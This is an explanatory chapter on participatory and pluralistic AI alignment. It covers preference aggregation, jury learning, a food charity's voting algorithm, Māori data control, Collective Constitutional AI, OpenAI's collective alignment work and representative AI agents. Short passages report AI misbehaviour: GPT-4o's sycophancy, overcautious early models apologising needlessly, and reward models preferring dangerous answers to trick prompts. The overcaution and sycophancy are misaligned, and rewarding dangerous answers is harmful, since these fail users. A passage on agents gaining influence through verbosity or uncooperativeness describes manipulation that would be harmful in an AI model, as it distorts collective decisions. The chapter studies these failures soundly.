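Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

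Comparisons record which response a person prefers, but not how much more it benefits them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the standard method ranks responses correctly when unrecorded differences between people act like the same random noise on every response. Random mistakes in people's answers may come close to this, but differences in income or religion affect some responses much more than others.

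Ignoring the strength of people's preferences also has an advantage, because it limits the influence of people whose preferences are most extreme. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous.

### Majorities, juries, spreads and personal assistants

Many classifiers learn from majority labels. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the training data record it as toxic and the other two answers are dropped. Majority voting cancels out many careless answers, counts everyone equally and is easy to explain. It works well when there is a correct answer, as in recognizing objects in photographs. When people disagree about values, though, the same minority can be outvoted every time.

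In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement among annotators using 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Annotators disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. A standard classifier makes one prediction per comment for everyone, and its predictions differed from Asian annotators' ratings by an average of 0.83 points and from Black annotators' ratings by 1.12.

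A developer who uses jury learning might give six of a jury's 12 seats to women. A model trained on the annotators' past ratings predicts how each of them would rate a new comment. The software then draws many juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of these averages. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, or ask for the smallest change in its members that would reverse the decision.

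The model's average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.81 for a version that knew only which groups people belonged to, so it learned something about individuals beyond their group membership. The gap between groups also nearly closed, with errors of 0.62 for Asian annotators and 0.65 for Black annotators.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed the designs of 16. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed 14% of decisions, though this doesn't show whether the new decisions were better. The annotators behind the original labels were 74% White, while about three quarters of the members of the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the original share. The juries reflect the moderators' views about who should decide, and neither they nor the original annotators mirror the general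 public.

The jurors never see the comment, so people whose ratings the model predicts badly are on the jury without having their views represented. Bad predictions are most likely for small groups, because the model fills gaps in their data with the ratings of people who seem similar. For example, only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the test data were Hispanic conservative men. If a group is too small to fill the juries, the software doesn't offer it and prompts the developer to collect more data. Gordon and colleagues reply to critics of the whole approach that every classifier already favors somebody's judgment, and that developers should choose openly whose judgment to use. This is a good argument for showing who is on the jury, but it doesn't establish that the developer should pick them.

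A developer can also keep annotators' disagreement in the model's output. For example, some classifiers predict what share of annotators would call a comment toxic, such as 40%. Gordon and colleagues object that this number shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why, so it doesn't help the developer much in deciding what to do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply a similar idea to reward models, giving each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. For prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving dangerous answers, a standard reward model scored the dangerous answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of their models did so 13% of the time when they ranked answers by the low end of their ranges. It judged helpfulness with 66%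 accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

Caution of this kind can hurt a minority that needs something most people dislike. Advice about the Pell Grant would get a wide range of scores, so a developer who avoids controversial responses might remove it again. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend a more modest use of the range, in which developers examine responses with widely varying scores to find out why they vary. A developer who did this might notice the low-income students who need the advice.

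Personalization avoids the vote. The grieving believer gets a response that mentions faith, and the unbeliever gets a secular one. Its supporters can point to PRISM, where more than half of the people preferred a different model, whichever one was chosen. But the assistant still has to be able to write both responses and learn which one a person wants. Community Alignment gives researchers more data on each person, with a median of 26 conversations per annotator compared with six in PRISM. A new user has no past conversations and gets the developer's default. People who give the same response very different scores, as some PRISM participants did, may not have a stable preference to learn.

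Giving each user the assistant they prefer can also harm that user or other people. Kirk and colleagues note that some people want humanlike assistants despite evidence that these can be harmful, and that one person's preferred assistant may conflict with other people's interests. A developer can respond by personalizing only within limits that apply to everyone, but people may disagree about those limits too.

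Some decisions can't be personalized. A moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down for everyone, and a food charity can't send the same donation to two places. For this reason, one charity's allocation system let its stakeholders vote.

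## Participation in building a system

The charity is 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which collects surplus food and sends it to organizations such as food pantries. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations helped to build an algorithm for choosing who gets each donation. They voted on the rule, but most of them had no part in deciding that the charity needed an algorithm. To judge a claim that people participated in building a system, it helps to ask which of these they could decide:

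- the goal: what the system is for, and whether anyone should build it;
- the data: what the system learns from, and who controls it;
- the rule: how the system weighs one consideration against another;
- deployment: where an organization uses the system, and who can overrule it;
- withdrawal: whether people can refuse, take back their data or stop the system.

### Unions, companies and Arnstein's ladder

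Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace participatory design to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or devalue their skills and wanted a say in how employers introduced the technology. Designers studied the work, and workers learned what the technology could do. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, note that the early movement understood power as decision-making. Even then, people did not share that power equally. Project leaders shaped the overall vision and designers made the technical decisions, while ordinary users had influence mainly by trying out prototypes.

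American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), makers of office technology involved users in order to improve products and save time and money. Users might get a better product, but they were unlikely to gain any control.

Sherry Arnstein described the problem of participation without power in a 1969 article about citizens' part in American urban programs. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs. It starts with manipulation, passes through informing and consultation, and ends with partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Without a transfer of power, she wrote, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

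Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, place AI projects on a similar scale. Its main steps are:

| Degree | What people do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State preferences or rank options that designers wrote | The designers |
| Co-design | Create options together with the designers | Both, or the designers after joint work |
| Ownership | Set the procedure as well as the result | The people affected |

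Delgado and colleagues add a step between consultation and co-design, in which people discuss options that someone else has defined. They do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. A project can also be at several steps at once. For example, people might control the data but only be consulted about the goal.

### Local knowledge and the right to a say

One argument for participation is that it produces better systems:

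1. People who live or work with a system know things that its designers don't.
2. They can express this knowledge in a form that the system can use.
3. A system that uses it will serve people better.

Ridge gives examples of such knowledge in *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that makes software for food charities. Dispatchers, who match donations to recipients, may know that a homeless shelter fills up when it rains, or that the manager of a community center leaves at 2:30 every Tuesday to pick up her daughter from school. Knowledge this specific is hard to put into an algorithm, so Ridge favors letting the software suggest recipients and leaving the decision to people. Testing whether participation makes a system better would take an experiment, but few projects build a second system without participants for comparison.

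Even if all three premises are true, they only justify consulting people. A designer could learn about the shelter in an interview and still make every decision.

The other argument doesn't depend on better results:

1. People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. AI systems make or shape some of these decisions.
3. The people affected should therefore have a say in how those systems work.

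Most people accept that those affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them. This principle is less obvious for a company's product, because customers who dislike the product can often leave. But the clients of a food pantry can't choose another allocation system, so they have a stronger claim than those customers to a say in how the system is built.

The principle also leaves open how people should participate. Birhane and colleagues argue that democratic institutions should settle matters of serious public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law. People who attend a company's workshop cannot hold the company to account the way citizens can with a government. This is a good reason not to substitute workshops for legislation, but there are many decisions that no law will ever cover. Participation also has practical limits. A researcher on a social welfare project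 told Delgado and colleagues that the children it affected had no say, because the law did not consider them capable of making decisions.

The two arguments for participation conflict when participants choose a rule that the designers think is worse. If participation is only a source of knowledge, designers with better evidence should overrule the participants, but if people have a right to a say, overruling them violates that right.

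### A food charity's voting algorithm

At 412 Food Rescue, a dispatcher chose a recipient organization for each donation, and a volunteer drove the food there. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer neighborhoods can mean longer drives for volunteers.

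Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year, counting a couple who took part together as one. The participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Everyone but the employees had answered an email from the charity. All but one of the 23 participants were white. The researchers paid $10 an hour, and 15 participants completed all the individual sessions.

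The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the food rescue process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to gather knowledge about deliveries, but it is a serious omission if people have a right to a say, because the clients depend on the result most. Lee and colleagues planned to include them in a later version.

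Each participant built a model of their own judgment:

1. The participant saw 40–50 pairs of imaginary organizations and chose which should get a donation. The organizations differed in travel time, number of clients, how long they had waited since the last donation, how many donations they had recently received, and the poverty, income and access to food in their neighborhood. The type of food also varied.
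2. In a later session, the participant wrote an explicit rule by giving points to each factor, then tested it on a few pairs and adjusted it.
3. Thirteen participants answered another 50–100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
4. The participant saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs.

The model trained on comparisons gives each organization a score:

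score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight that the participant's choices imply. Suppose a participant's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty. A nearby organization with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores −0.1, while a more distant one in a poorer area, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, scores 0.3. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, a larger gap between scores makes the participant more likely to choose the higher-scoring organization.

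Fourteen participants answered 50 new comparisons as a test. According to figures from Lee and colleagues, the models trained on comparisons predicted 83% of these answers on average and the explicit rules predicted 78%, although one participant's trained model predicted only 56%, barely better than chance. Of the 15 participants who made a choice, ten preferred their trained model and five preferred their explicit rule. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose a rule that predicted 76% of his answers over a model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

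A model that predicts people's choices well also reproduces the inconsistencies they would reject on reflection. The way people were asked for their preferences seems to have affected what they valued. One employee favored short travel times when comparing pairs, because she was thinking of daily operations, but favored poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She kept the trained model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice, although the rule also reflected her own values.

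When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the eligible organizations, and a Borda count, which awards points by rank, combines the rankings. All but one participant thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. These votes are divided evenly within each group, so each employee's model has about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organization's model has three. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organizations, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

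Models can vote on every donation, which no group of volunteers could do, but Delgado and colleagues warn that such models become stale as people change their minds. A researcher they interviewed about a resource allocation project said that many people's priorities changed while they were answering the questions, so modeling them was like "trying to hit a moving target". The food charity's final algorithm also included the models of eight people who had left before the study ended. Lee and colleagues hoped to build an open version in which people could update their models at any time.

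### What changed at the food charity

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations per organization (median) | 2 | 4 |
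| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Poverty rate of the recipient's area (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Distance per donation (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas without making drives longer. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the types of food an organization accepts. Lee and colleagues had not yet tried the algorithm in the field.

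The comparison also can't show that participation made the algorithm better. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which means it spread donations more evenly than the voting algorithm did. A developer working alone could have favored the organizations that had waited longest, and might have done as well. Birhane and colleagues respond to demands for proof by arguing that participation has gradual benefits, such as confidence and shared knowledge, that a cost-benefit analysis can miss. That is true, but the evenness of donations is easy to measure, and Lee and colleagues could have tested a rule written without participants in the same simulation.

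The evidence that people learned something is stronger. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Employees also discovered that they disagreed with one another about whether to favor medium-sized or large organizations. These findings support the argument from local knowledge more directly than the allocation figures do.

All participants said they saw the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy because the charity was open and included several groups. Eight became more sympathetic toward the charity, some because they had seen how hard the decisions were. One volunteer came to trust it less because its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. She may have been right, since the models had shown her a real difference in priorities. A donor thought the algorithm was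 fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. People who never met the researchers may not share that trust, and most participants were already helping the charity or receiving food from it when they volunteered for the study.

### A community that kept its data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, offers an example of community ownership. Birhane and colleagues report that in 2018 the Māori community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other language tools. Despite pressure from a research culture that favors open data, the community refused to share the recordings with companies and established protocols for Māori control of the data. It argued that sharing would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future. It also required that any technology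 built from the recordings be made by Māori people and benefit them directly.

More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part in Masakhane, a community of researchers and speakers of African languages. They moved freely between roles, voted on meeting agendas, and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues consider the project empowering, but worry that companies with more computing power could take the shared data and keep the profits. Masakhane's members controlled how they did the work, while the Māori community also controlled what happened to the data afterward.

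Refusing to share makes it hard for outside researchers to check or improve the tools, and a Māori speaker who wants a commercial assistant to understand the language may have to wait longer. Refusal also protects only the recordings the community holds, since a company may find Māori speech elsewhere. Somebody also has to speak for the community, whose members may disagree, and Birhane and colleagues caution that the word "community" can hide differences in power. These problems are reasons to look closely at how the community makes its decisions, but they don't give a company a better claim to make those decisions.

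### Writing the tests for a language model

People can also decide what counts as a good result. In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice. These practitioners bring together people who were harmed and people who caused the harm, and aim to repair the harm instead of punishing someone. Six of the nine then joined a "dreaming session", in which they checked the findings, heard a short introduction to AI and imagined technology that could help them mediate a fictional conflict.

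The project produced six principles and 12 questions for judging a language model's responses. The principle "Violence creates more violence", for example, led to one question about whether the suggested actions are nonviolent and another about whether the response avoids words such as "punishment". The practitioners also named tasks they wanted help with, including preparing agendas and compiling statistics for funders. Wang and colleagues planned to run each prompt ten times on several models and have annotators rate the responses on each question. They had not begun testing when they published, so it isn't known whether any model does well or whether the questions identify the most useful one.

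Unlike most annotators, these practitioners supplied their own idea of quality, although the researchers turned it into questions. They also spoke for others when they put session transcripts and analysis of people's tone on their wish list. Wang and colleagues say that the chosen uses don't involve interacting with the people in a session, but those people would be recorded and may have strong views about it.

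The fictional conflict and the introduction to AI may have influenced what the practitioners imagined. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, 2026) tried to account for this kind of influence when they asked 15 American educators how AI could help students explore careers. The educators first discussed their own practice and ideas, then watched a video of possible uses, and then designed a system on an online board by adding, removing and connecting functions. The researchers tracked when each idea appeared so that they could separate initial concerns from responses to the video. But the discussion before the video lasted only about five minutes, and an idea that came after it may still be the educator's own, like the IBM user's voicemail reminder.

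The materials participants are given can also prevent them from expressing some ideas. Lee and colleagues chose their factors from those the charity's stakeholders had mentioned most often in an earlier study. They left out the type of organization to avoid prompting prejudice about the organization's clients. This was sensible, but a participant who wanted to put shelters ahead of after-school programs could not express that preference.

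### How much power projects share

The three projects gave people different decisions:

| Decision | Food charity | Māori speech data | Restorative justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The charity and researchers set it | The community set it | Researchers proposed an AI tool; practitioners chose tasks |
| Data | Researchers selected factors that stakeholders had raised | The community recorded and controls it | Practitioners supply examples of their work |
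| Rule | Participants set the weights and the voting shares | The community builds its own tools | Practitioners supplied the principles; researchers wrote the questions |
| Deployment | The charity decides, and a dispatcher can overrule the algorithm | The tools must benefit Māori people | Not yet reached |
| Withdrawal | People could leave, but their models kept voting | The community refused to share | Practitioners can decline to use the tool |

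Delgado and colleagues analyzed 80 papers describing participatory work on AI systems. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. Eight let people help shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them decide against using AI. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Sixty-eight projects collected preferences or values through methods such as interviews and surveys, and 57 of those did so only once.

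The zero partly results from how Delgado and colleagues selected the papers. They looked for projects that had designed an AI system, and a community that rejected AI would rarely produce such a paper. The other figures are harder to explain this way.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) object that participation in such arrangements is often unpaid labor. People who classify photos to pass a reCAPTCHA test, or whose phones supply traffic data to Google Maps, improve a company's product, often without knowing it. They also criticize "participation-washing", in which an organization uses workshops to make its decisions look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay contributors. They also call for consultation suited to each setting, and for long-term partnerships when a project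 claims to serve justice.

Birhane and colleagues would not call the first of these participation, because in their view people participate only if they know they are doing so. That definition seems more useful for judging a company's claims, since otherwise any platform could call its users participants. The definition does not weaken the case for paying people who contribute unknowingly.

Researchers who run participatory projects reply that they have little time and money. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, which was still better than nothing. Researchers also say that participants have other commitments and can't attend every meeting. Delgado and colleagues answer that some forms of participation are worse than none, because they can exploit people or take the place of a stronger form. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people grow tired of repeated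 consultations that change nothing. Two hours can be worthwhile if the organizers say beforehand what participants' input can change. Delgado and colleagues similarly recommend that each project specify how much authority participants will have.

### Whether participation can work for general-purpose models

A food charity knows whom its algorithm serves. The developer of a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many tasks, does not. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that this places a "participatory ceiling" on such models:

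1. Participation depends on knowing the task, the setting and the people affected.
2. A foundation model has no fixed set of tasks, so its developer can't identify all the people affected or the harms they might suffer.
3. The companies that build these models are not accountable to any particular community.
4. Communities therefore can't meaningfully shape the model itself.

They classify RLHF, as developers usually practice it, as consultation in every respect, because the developer sets the aims and people can only adjust a model that already exists.

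Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation to two layers above the foundation model. In the middle layer, people in a field such as healthcare or journalism would develop shared data, standards and governance. In the top layer, the people affected would shape a particular application, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Elmqvist and colleagues also focus on systems built on top of foundation models, because no community has the money and scale needed to train one. The restorative justice project fits this plan but also shows its limits. Practitioners can reject a model that fails their tests but can't retrain it, and an adapted model inherits the biases of the one beneath it.

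The argument for a ceiling is a strong objection to having one group oversee everything a model does, but a weaker objection to giving people a say in particular decisions. People can discuss whether an assistant should volunteer opinions about elections, for example, without a list of everything else it might do. Today's companies lack accountability, but laws or contracts could change that. A community that withholds its data, as the Māori community did, also has some influence over what a general-purpose model can learn.

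Some researchers are looking for technical ways around the problem. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that combine models from many contributors. In principle, these models could vote on decisions, as they did for the food charity, or those that contributed more could have more influence. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they stress that they did not implement collective governance. Weighting votes by contribution would also favor people with the skills and money to build models.

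*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) gives citizens more control over the rule. Citizens decide how much weight different values should have before an algorithm divides a shared budget among projects, and afterward they get receipts showing how it spent their share. But like the food charity's algorithm, this one does a single known job for a known group of people. To change how a general-purpose assistant behaves, people still need its developer to ask for their views and act on them.

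## Public input into the rules of AI assistants

Anthropic, OpenAI and a team at Google DeepMind have tested ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an Anthropic chatbot and voted on them. In 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked AI responses for OpenAI, which used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec. In 2026, the Google DeepMind team tested AI agents that join policy discussions on people's behalf. People's influence in such projects depends on what they see, who turns their answers into rules, who can refuse the result, and whether the project changes a model that people use.

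### A constitution by vote

With Constitutional AI, a developer can train a different assistant by changing the written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with principles from the public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that experiments with public input into AI.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 people to match US adults on age, gender, income and region for the project described in Anthropic's 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.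 But many people may have heard of ChatGPT without having discussed it that month, and they may want different things from it.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

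After CIP moderated the statements, 275 remained. Many of the statements it removed were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals took judgment. For example, CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. Today's AI agents can send emails, so the statement would now deserve a vote.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers scored each statement:

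consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. The larger group had nearly twice as many members as the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, but it would score 0.57 and fail.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on law and AI, warns that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The cutoff was stricter than a simple majority, because a statement needed at least 72% support in each group to pass. But it protected only the groups that the software found. A small minority spread across both groups, like the low-income students who needed advice about the Pell Grant, could still lose every vote. Participants did approve a principle about people with disabilities.

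Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements to match. They chose this cutoff to make training more likely to succeed, not on the basis of public opinion. Chance also affected which statements near the cutoff were kept, because each remaining statement received at most 139 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a group's measured support could easily be off by ten points.

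The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to a model. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, an idea that many people had proposed counted only once. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, could stress an idea by repeating it, and it uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic said it wasn't sure that merging the statements was the right choice.

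### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The method left out questions on which the two groups disagreed, such as whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic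 called this difference clear but small. With only one model per constitution, it is hard to know whether a second pair would show the same gap.

On opinion survey questions, the public's model resembled the American public less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's model refusing to give an opinion more often. These refusals are not necessarily a failure, because people with firm political views may still want an assistant to stay out of politics. But the public's model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

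The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences. They didn't measure how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this remained untested. The researchers also let the models decide what to do when principles conflict. Both models trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

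Decisions outside the constitution also affected the models' behavior. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they might answer "hey" with an apology for their harmful earlier responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Participants had no say over that weight, although it probably had more effect than most of the principles did.

### Anthropic's current constitution

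These were research models, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote or survey. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith thank 17 outside commenters by name, including a bishop, a priest and several AI researchers. They also want to develop more formal ways for Claude to express disagreement with the document. In the announcement, Anthropic hopes that an outside community will arise to critique such documents.

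In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) criticizes this, pointing out that the new constitution never refers to the 2023 experiment and arguing that it incorporates none of the lessons. The second claim is harder to establish. The public had asked for balance, and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a principle in the constitution that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. But Anthropic could have arrived at this principle without the experiment, so the resemblance doesn't show that the public had any influence.

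A May 2026 post reports on conversations with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes might inform Claude's constitution. One conversation, about mentors who act as an external conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, although the pause to use the tool may explain some of the effect. The outside participants contributed knowledge but had no power to decide anything.

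Anthropic has also heard from far more people than voted in 2023. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The team behind the study says it uses its findings to change Claude's behavior. But participants did not vote on rules, and the study included only people who already used Claude.

### From OpenAI's rankings to its rules

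In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge responses rather than principles. Participants came from many countries, and about a third lived in the US. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. They ranked four responses to each prompt. One came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions, which reduces the risk that the options are all alike.

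In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI adds that participants rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. They could also write their own criteria, but only the researchers saw these, whereas participants on Polis could support each other's ideas.

To compare participants' answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of responses, as researchers often do with rankings, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and 80% would mean agreement on nearly five of the six pairs.

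Agreement near 80% is high, given that people in the small test with ChatGPT questions agreed with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. But OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences. The ranker may have agreed with participants because it had already learned what people like, regardless of the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence about the Spec.

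Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An invented example from the first of these areas shows how a disagreement could become a rule:

1. A user asks for a one-sided speech in favor of a new tax. The four responses are a refusal, a balanced essay, a speech with a disclaimer and a full speech. Most participants rank the full speech first and explain why.
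2. The ranker puts the balanced essay first. The Spec says that the assistant should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, but OpenAI notes that this sentence allows several interpretations.
3. A reasoning model or a researcher studies the disagreement and proposes clearer wording.
4. If a model wrote the proposal, the ranker applies the new wording to see whether it now agrees with participants more often. If a researcher wrote it, a model checks whether participants' explanations support it.
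5. OpenAI's internal reviewers accept, postpone or reject the proposal.

The two ways of writing proposals have different strengths. For one real conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings. The automated method is also partly circular, because it favors whatever wording makes one particular model's rankings agree with people's, and another model might apply the same wording differently.

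OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. Reviewers had reservations in this area. They considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, which nobody could judge from single conversations.

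The study's most important limitation is that participants never saw the final proposals. Somebody might rank the full speech first and still oppose a general rule that allows such speeches, because a political campaign could use it to produce thousands of them. The shelter director's case-by-case choices and general rules also differed in the food charity project. OpenAI concedes that it would have to go back and ask people to find out what they think of a proposal.

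Asking the participants in the August study to vote on the final proposals would have taken little work compared with the study itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months earlier, describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as the model's behavior, and reports that their views led directly to some modifications.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the final text. The public can respond through feedback forms and published criticism, and OpenAI says that it is investing in further collective alignment work. A new rule may take time to affect ChatGPT because the Spec usually runs up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. Models can also break an established rule,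 as GPT-4o broke the rule against sycophancy after an update.

### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to help write the rules for every new AI product. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could represent people in many discussions at once. Each agent first interviews the person it represents, then joins other people's agents in a written discussion, where each agent sends one message per round. A separate agent drafts the policy and revises it after every round.

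The researchers began by simulating the people as well. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group reached agreement at the earliest opportunity. This may be due more to the task than to the method, because almost anyone can accept a policy statement that is general enough. The researchers then made the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

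They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

Suppose a person wants to divide the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Naming specific figures also helped, and honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Even small effects can be statistically significant with this many discussions. These advantages have little to do with whose position is better.

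A person who feels strongly about a subject may reasonably want a more forceful agent. But if people learn which instructions work, those who want to manipulate the result will use them too. In the later study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this. A word limit would remove the advantage of long messages. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of messages to use whenever it likes, though they haven't tested this. It would be harder to correct for differences between the models behind the agents, especially if some people could afford better ones.

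For that study, the researchers recruited 746 Americans, who tried three ways of contributing to a budget:

- **Direct discussion.** The person debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents.** The person's agent interviewed them and then took part in the discussion for them.
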